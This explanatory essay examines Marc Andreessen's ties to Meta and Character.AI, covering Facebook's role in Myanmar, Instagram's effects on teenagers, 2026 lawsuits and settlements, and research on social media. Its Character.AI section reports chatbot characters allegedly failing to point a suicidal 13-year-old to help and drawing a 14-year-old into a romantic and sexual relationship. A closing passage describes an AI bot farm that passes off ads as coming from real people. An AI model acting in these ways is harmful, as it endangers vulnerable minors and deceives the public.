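Andreessen has ties to two companies that critics accuse of harming children. He has sat on the board of Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) since 2008. In 2023 his firm, a16z, led a $150 million investment in Character.AI, whose chatbots play friends, lovers and fictional characters. There is no public evidence that he personally made the decisions critics object to at either company. He could not have imposed his view at Meta, because Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, controls more than half of the shareholder votes.

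### Growth at Facebook

In February 2012, as Facebook prepared to go public, Zuckerberg told future shareholders that the company's saying "Move fast and break things" meant that a company that never breaks anything is probably moving too slowly. This was sensible advice for programmers, who could often repair a faulty page within hours. In 2014 he replaced it with "Move fast with stable infrastructure" because fixing so many faults had begun to slow the company down. Both sayings were about the company's software and didn't address harm to its users.

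Andrew Bosworth, a vice-president, did write about that harm in a June 2016 memo to his colleagues called "The Ugly". He wrote that someone might die because of bullies on Facebook, or that terrorists might use its tools to plan an attack, "and still we connect people". He argued that the value of connecting people justified everything the company did to grow, including "questionable contact importing practices".

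BuzzFeed News published the memo in March 2018. Bosworth replied that he had not agreed with it even when he wrote it, and had wanted to start a discussion. Zuckerberg said he and most people at the company had strongly disagreed with it and had never believed that the ends justify the means.

If the disavowals are true, the memo is weak evidence of what Facebook's leaders believed. But it shows that at least one of them had thought about deaths and discussed them with colleagues two years before the memo became public. The memo's author had deliberated, but he gave growth so much weight that no harm could outweigh it.

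Until 2019, Facebook also based staff bonuses partly on how many new users it gained. Investors cared about growth too. In July 2018 the company forecast slower revenue growth and higher costs, partly because it was spending more on safety, and its shares fell 19 percent in a day. The revenue forecast probably caused most of the fall, but the fall gave executives no reason to think investors wanted more caution.

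### Myanmar

Few people in Myanmar had internet access before about 2013. Mobile phones then became cheap, many came with Facebook already installed, and by 2018 the country had about 18 million Facebook users. Some used the site to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. In July 2014 a false accusation of rape spread on Facebook and set off riots in Mandalay in which two people died.

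Steve Stecklow of Reuters reported in 2018 that several outsiders had warned Facebook. One of them, the entrepreneur David Madden, said in a May 2015 talk at its headquarters that Facebook risked playing the part in Myanmar that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. In early 2015, only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook could read Burmese.

In August 2017, Myanmar's army attacked Rohingya villages after militants had raided police posts. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. A year later, a United Nations fact-finding mission estimated that at least 10,000 people had died and said prosecutors should investigate the army's commanders for genocide. The mission called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and the company's response "slow and ineffective". It did not determine how much violence Facebook posts had caused, and asked for an independent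 investigation.

Facebook commissioned its own assessment from Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit consultancy. When Facebook published the results in November 2018, it accepted that it had not done enough before that year to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. By that November, it had hired dozens of Burmese-speaking reviewers and removed the army chief's account.

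There is strong evidence that Facebook helped people spread hatred in Myanmar, but much weaker evidence that it increased the killing, because soldiers acting on orders did most of it. The economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found better causal evidence in Germany, where attacks on refugees rose with anti-refugee posts on Facebook, mainly in towns where many people used it. The link disappeared when the internet or Facebook was down. This makes it plausible that posts led to some mob attacks in Myanmar, though an attack by a few neighbours is very different from a military campaign.

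More reflection would probably have changed what Facebook did here. A hundred reviewers at $20,000 a year each would have cost $2 million in 2015, a small amount for a company that made a profit of $3.7 billion that year. Its leaders had to take an interest in a country that brought in little revenue and ask whether anyone at the company could read what its new users were posting. Philosophers would call this culpable ignorance if the executives who heard the warnings failed to follow them up.

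### What Meta knew about teenagers

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave thousands of internal documents to the Wall Street Journal. Researchers at Instagram, which Facebook owns, wrote on a 2019 slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." According to another presentation, among teenagers who had had suicidal thoughts, 13 percent in Britain and 6 percent in the United States traced those thoughts to Instagram.

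Facebook replied that the newspaper had misread the research. The "one in three" referred to girls who already had problems with body image, not to all girls. On eleven of twelve subjects, including loneliness and sadness, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. Some findings came from only about 40 teenagers. These are fair points, and surveys of this kind also ask people to judge what caused their own feelings, which they may get wrong in either direction.

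In 2019 Instagram temporarily banned filters that imitate the results of cosmetic surgery. According to a complaint that American states filed in 2023, staff who worried about girls' health consulted outside experts and wanted to make the ban permanent, but Zuckerberg overruled them in April 2020. He allegedly said that users wanted the filters and that he had seen no data showing harm. If the complaint is accurate, the company deliberated for months before Zuckerberg, like the defenders of leaded petrol, required evidence of harm that nobody had yet tried to collect.

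In October 2021, Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned as a consultant, sent Zuckerberg and other executives the results of a survey in which about one in eight Instagram users under 16 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. Béjar later testified for the states. *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports his testimony that Meta was obsessed with increasing user numbers. He also said that Meta's own studies found young users having harmful experiences much more often than it admitted in public. Fortune (2023) had reported similar allegations that Zuckerberg and other leaders knew of harms and that some employees had misgivings.

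### The American trials

US law protects platforms from most liability for what users post, so plaintiffs have focused on design features such as endless feeds and autoplaying videos. Two juries decided against Meta in March 2026.

In the first case, ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that jurors imposed a $375 million penalty after finding that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about their sexual exploitation. In August the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, added $567 million. He compared Meta's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to their pollution. This is close to what economists call an externality, a harm to people outside a transaction, except that many of the children harmed were users. He limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month but did not restrict endless feeds, because restricting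 only Meta's would put it at a disadvantage to rivals that also have them.

The second jury, in Los Angeles, heard the case of a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., who said she became addicted to social media as a child. Jurors found that negligence by Meta and by Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. They awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict and that Meta appealed in July. The company says teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app".

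The largest case ended without a verdict. A trial of claims by 29 states began in Oakland, California, on 18 August. The states' lawyers questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", a feature that prompts teenagers to close the app, and accused him of promoting it in public although few teenagers used it. On 26 August Meta agreed to settle with 51 attorneys general. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the agreement with the 29 states that day.

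| Case against Meta | Result in 2026 | Finding of harm? |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico | $375 million from the jury in March, $567 million from the judge in August | Yes, but Meta says it will appeal |
| K.G.M., Los Angeles | $6 million in March, shared with YouTube | Yes, but Meta has appealed |
| First federal school-district case | Settled in May | No |
| States' case, Oakland | Settled in August for up to $17.1 billion | No |
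| Second Los Angeles case | Meta settled in October | No |

Outsiders can infer little about who was right from the two settlements with individual plaintiffs, because a company may pay to avoid the expense and publicity of a trial. In the school-district case, Google, TikTok and Snap had also settled, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies. The group expects the next such trial in January 2027. In the second Los Angeles case, Meta settled during jury selection, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*, leaving Snap as the only defendant.

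The states' agreement with Meta changes more. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists its terms. Users under 18 will be limited to two hours a day and blocked between midnight and 6am unless a parent lifts these restrictions. Meta must stop offering these users the cosmetic-surgery filters that Zuckerberg allegedly kept in 2020, and must let an independent auditor examine its records.

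Some terms depend on whether Meta's rivals accept similar rules. If they do, the daily limit falls to one hour. *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms* (Deese, 2026) reports that about $12.1 billion of the money is certain and that Meta will owe the other $5 billion only if rivals adopt comparable protections. The states seem to have accepted that a company loses less by protecting children when its competitors have to do the same. If other apps have no similar limit, a teenager who reaches hers on Instagram can switch to one of them.

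The money alone may not deter Meta much. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta's revenue was $201 billion in 2025. Spread over ten years, $17.1 billion is less than 1 percent of that revenue a year. The time limits could cost Meta more, since it earns money by showing advertisements to people using its apps.

### Does social media harm teenagers?

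Scientists disagree about how much social media harms teenagers, and the verdicts do not settle the question. A jury can decide that an app harmed one woman even if it does most people no harm, and a scientist who measures the average effect may not detect the harm to her.

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in teenage depression since the early 2010s. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who reviewed the book in *Nature*, replied that the evidence was mostly correlational and that unhappy teenagers may use social media more. A committee of the American National Academies had concluded in 2023 that existing research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population.

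Even the correlations depend on which technologies and which adolescents researchers study. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the differences in their well-being. In 2022, Jean Twenge, Haidt and colleagues reanalysed similar data, looking only at girls' use of social media, and found correlations of around 0.2, which would explain about 4 percent of the differences.

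Experiments are better evidence of cause. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American adults to quit Facebook for four weeks in 2018. In a much larger experiment with Meta before the 2020 election, they paid some people to quit Facebook or Instagram for six weeks and compared them with people who quit for only one week. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used a natural experiment. Facebook reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, so they could compare students' mental health before and after it arrived.

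| Study | Comparison | Change in well-being or mental health, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Braghieri and colleagues, 2022 | Facebook arrives at a college | 0.085 worse |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2020 | Four weeks without Facebook | 0.09 better |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2025 | Six weeks without Facebook | 0.06 better |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2025 | Six weeks without Instagram | 0.04 better |

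These effects are small. An improvement of 0.06 would make a typical person happier than about 52 percent of people instead of 50. In the Instagram experiment, most of the benefit seemed to go to women under 25.

In 2024, the psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined the results of 27 experiments and found that using less social media had an average benefit of about 0.09 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that he had included experiments lasting a week or less, and that people may feel worse at first because they miss the app, just as smokers feel worse right after quitting.

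Hardly any of these experiments involved children. In a Danish trial with 89 families, parents and children cut their leisure screen time to three hours a week for two weeks, and the children's behaviour and emotional problems improved by about half a standard deviation. That is a much larger effect, but the families gave up nearly all their leisure screen time, and the parents who rated their children knew which group their family was in.

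A small average effect could also hide serious harm to a minority. If an app made 5 percent of teenagers worse off by a full standard deviation and didn't affect the rest, the average effect would be 0.05 standard deviations, about as small as those in the table. The average could be the same if the app slightly harmed everybody, or if it badly hurt some and helped others. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to follow many thousands of teenagers and look separately at those who were already vulnerable.

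Experiments on individuals also miss effects on whole groups. A girl who gives up Instagram while her friends stay on it may feel left out, even if all of them would be happier without it. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much money they would want in exchange for leaving Instagram for four weeks. On average they wanted $47 if everyone else stayed, but they would have paid $10 for everyone at their college, including themselves, to leave.

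That result weakens one of the best arguments for social media's value. In Allcott and colleagues' first experiment, the median user wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks, which suggests that people benefit a lot from a free service. Many surely do, including migrants who keep in touch with their families and patients who find others with the same rare disease. But some of the $100 may be compensation for being the only one to leave. Andreessen argues that customers will drop a product that isn't worth having, but this argument is weak when each customer stays because the others do.

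Meta was better placed than anyone to find out more. According to a court filing by school districts, it worked with the research company Nielsen in 2020 on an experiment called Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta then ended the project. The filing alleges that an employee compared keeping quiet about such results to what tobacco companies had done. Meta says it ended the project because the method was flawed.

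A week-long study in which participants know what the researchers are testing has flaws, but a company that wanted the answer could have run a longer one. Nobody knew in 2020 how large the effect on teenagers was, but the leaders had enough specific warnings to justify paying for a better study. In this case a habit of reflection would probably not have been enough. Meta employed people to investigate these harms, and its leaders read some of the findings, but they had weaker reasons to act on bad news than to keep teenagers using the apps.

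### Companion chatbots at Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built one of the first convincing chatbots at Google. Executives would not release it, partly because they thought it did not meet the company's safety and fairness standards. The two engineers left and founded Character.AI in 2021. Shazeer told a16z in a 2023 interview that he wanted to get the technology to people immediately, not in five years when somebody had solved all the problems.

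Users of Character.AI could create a character or choose someone else's, and talk to it for as long as they liked. It answered in the first person and stayed in its role. A notice told users that everything the characters said was made up. In the United States, children could use the service from the age of 13. In March 2023, a16z announced an investment that valued the company at $1 billion. Active users were then spending about two hours a day on the service, which impressed investors but could also mean that some users had become dependent.

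People already had reason to worry. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum was disturbed by how readily people confided in ELIZA, his very simple chatbot. Five days after a16z announced its investment, a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had died by suicide after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on a different app. In June 2023 several a16z partners published an enthusiastic article about people who treated chatbots as friends and romantic partners. So the firm knew that users were forming attachments, though there is no evidence that it knew of any danger to a particular child.

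Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023. Her parents alleged that she had repeatedly told a character on Character.AI about her suicidal feelings and that the app never directed her to help. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) links Setzer's breakdown to a romantic and sexual relationship with one of the app's characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024, and other families later sued as well.

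In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to go ahead. The judge was deciding only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a case. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with several families in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused either death.

The number of deaths also can't show whether the app caused any of them. State attorneys general say that 2.1 million of Character.AI's American accounts belong to minors. Roughly 7 in every 100,000 Americans aged 13 to 17 die by suicide each year, so about 150 deaths a year would occur among that many teenagers even if the app had no effect. The chat records are better evidence because they show what the characters said to a child in crisis, but they can't show what Setzer, who was already seeing a therapist, would have done without the app.

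Some users may have benefited. In a 2024 study by Bethanie Maples and colleagues, 30 of about 1,000 students who used Replika, another companion chatbot, said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The students had chosen to use the app and reported its effects themselves, so this is weak evidence too. In 2025, Cathy Fang and colleagues assigned 981 adults to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use.

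By October 2024 Character.AI was showing a helpline message to users who mentioned self-harm, and that December it introduced a more restricted model for teenagers. In November 2025 it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. It said minors made up less than 10 percent of its users.

Judging by that figure, more deliberation at the start could have changed the outcome with only a modest sacrifice. The founders could have opened the service to adults first, added the helpline message before the launch, and let in teenagers once they knew how adults reacted. None of this required solving all the problems in five years. Some teenagers would have lied about their age, so these steps would have reduced the danger without removing it. The founders had seen a large company hold back a chatbot, understood why, and thought it was being too cautious. They may have been right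 about most users, but they needed to decide separately how to handle a 13-year-old in distress.

### Who paid at Character.AI

The investors profited before the lawsuits began. In August 2024 Google rehired Shazeer and De Freitas and paid to license the company's technology. AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process, Proposes to Sell Some Assets to Disney* (2026) reports a fee of $2.7 billion. Press reports at the time said that the deal bought out investors at about two and a half times the 2023 valuation. Setzer had died six months before the deal, and his mother sued two months after it. Nobody has shown that a16z knew about the death when it was paid, but its partners could have ignored every long-term risk and still made an excellent return.

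Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had debts of more than $50 million and also blamed high development costs. The bankruptcy therefore does not clearly show that lawsuits or lost customers punish companies for harmful products, because a company that had lost its founders and could not afford to develop its models might have failed anyway.

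On 2 December, the Character.AI Team (2026) announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won with an offer of over $32 million in cash and other payment for the app, the brand and the AI models. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay another $20 million for a licence and some of the company's legal claims. The two bids total about a twentieth of what a16z and other investors said the company was worth in 2023.

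Forty-two attorneys general had tried to block the sale because the company holds children's private conversations. Harrison Dupré reports that a judge made the company reveal who was behind the buyer, an investment firm called Octave Advisors. The company says it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

Anyone who discovers an injury now would have to claim against a bankrupt company or try to prove that someone richer shares the blame. The families who settled in January were better off because Google was also a defendant. Liability gave the company's remaining managers a reason to protect children in 2025, but it gave a16z hardly any reason to ask for that protection in 2023, when protection would have done the most good.

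### Judging an investor by his worst companies

Two companies are too few to judge Andreessen's record, and critics have collected more examples. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, presents a survey of 18 investments by Andreessen's firm, a16z. The survey comes from the Midas Project, a group that campaigns for stricter treatment of AI companies. The investments include gambling platforms, financial companies that authorities have accused of fraud, a site that hosts tools for making sexual deepfakes, and AI companions. Johnston argues that they form a pattern, and that the lax regulation a16z lobbies for would benefit the firm. He says a16z did not respond to a request for comment.

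Johnston also says that these are among the firm's "most notorious" investments and that the survey is not comprehensive, which makes it poor evidence of a pattern. Suppose that 2 percent of start-ups cause a scandal, whoever funds them. A firm that has backed 1,000 companies would then have about 20 scandals and a firm that has backed 100 would have about two, even if both are equally careful. A supporter of the larger firm could just as easily choose its 18 most useful companies and call that a pattern.

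Researchers could fairly compare a16z with several similar firms by examining every investment the firms made in the same years. They could ask people who did not know the outcomes or which firm had invested to read each company's original plans and predict what harm it might do. The results would show whether a16z backs more companies with foreseeable dangers than the other firms do. Researchers would also have to count benefits, since a firm that takes more risks may do more good as well as more harm.

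One very successful company can make up for a venture fund's losses on others, but its success does not help a family whose child has died.

A single investment can also be criticised regardless of the rest of the portfolio. In October 2025 a16z's programme for new start-ups invested $1 million in Doublespeed, which runs thousands of fake social media accounts so that AI-generated advertisements seem to come from real people. Its promotional video called it "the only VC-backed bot farm in America". Johnston quotes its founder, Zuhair Lakhani, as saying that the food supplement advertisements he had worked on should be "kind of illegal". An investor could see the problem without predicting any distant consequences, because the company's service was to deceive people.
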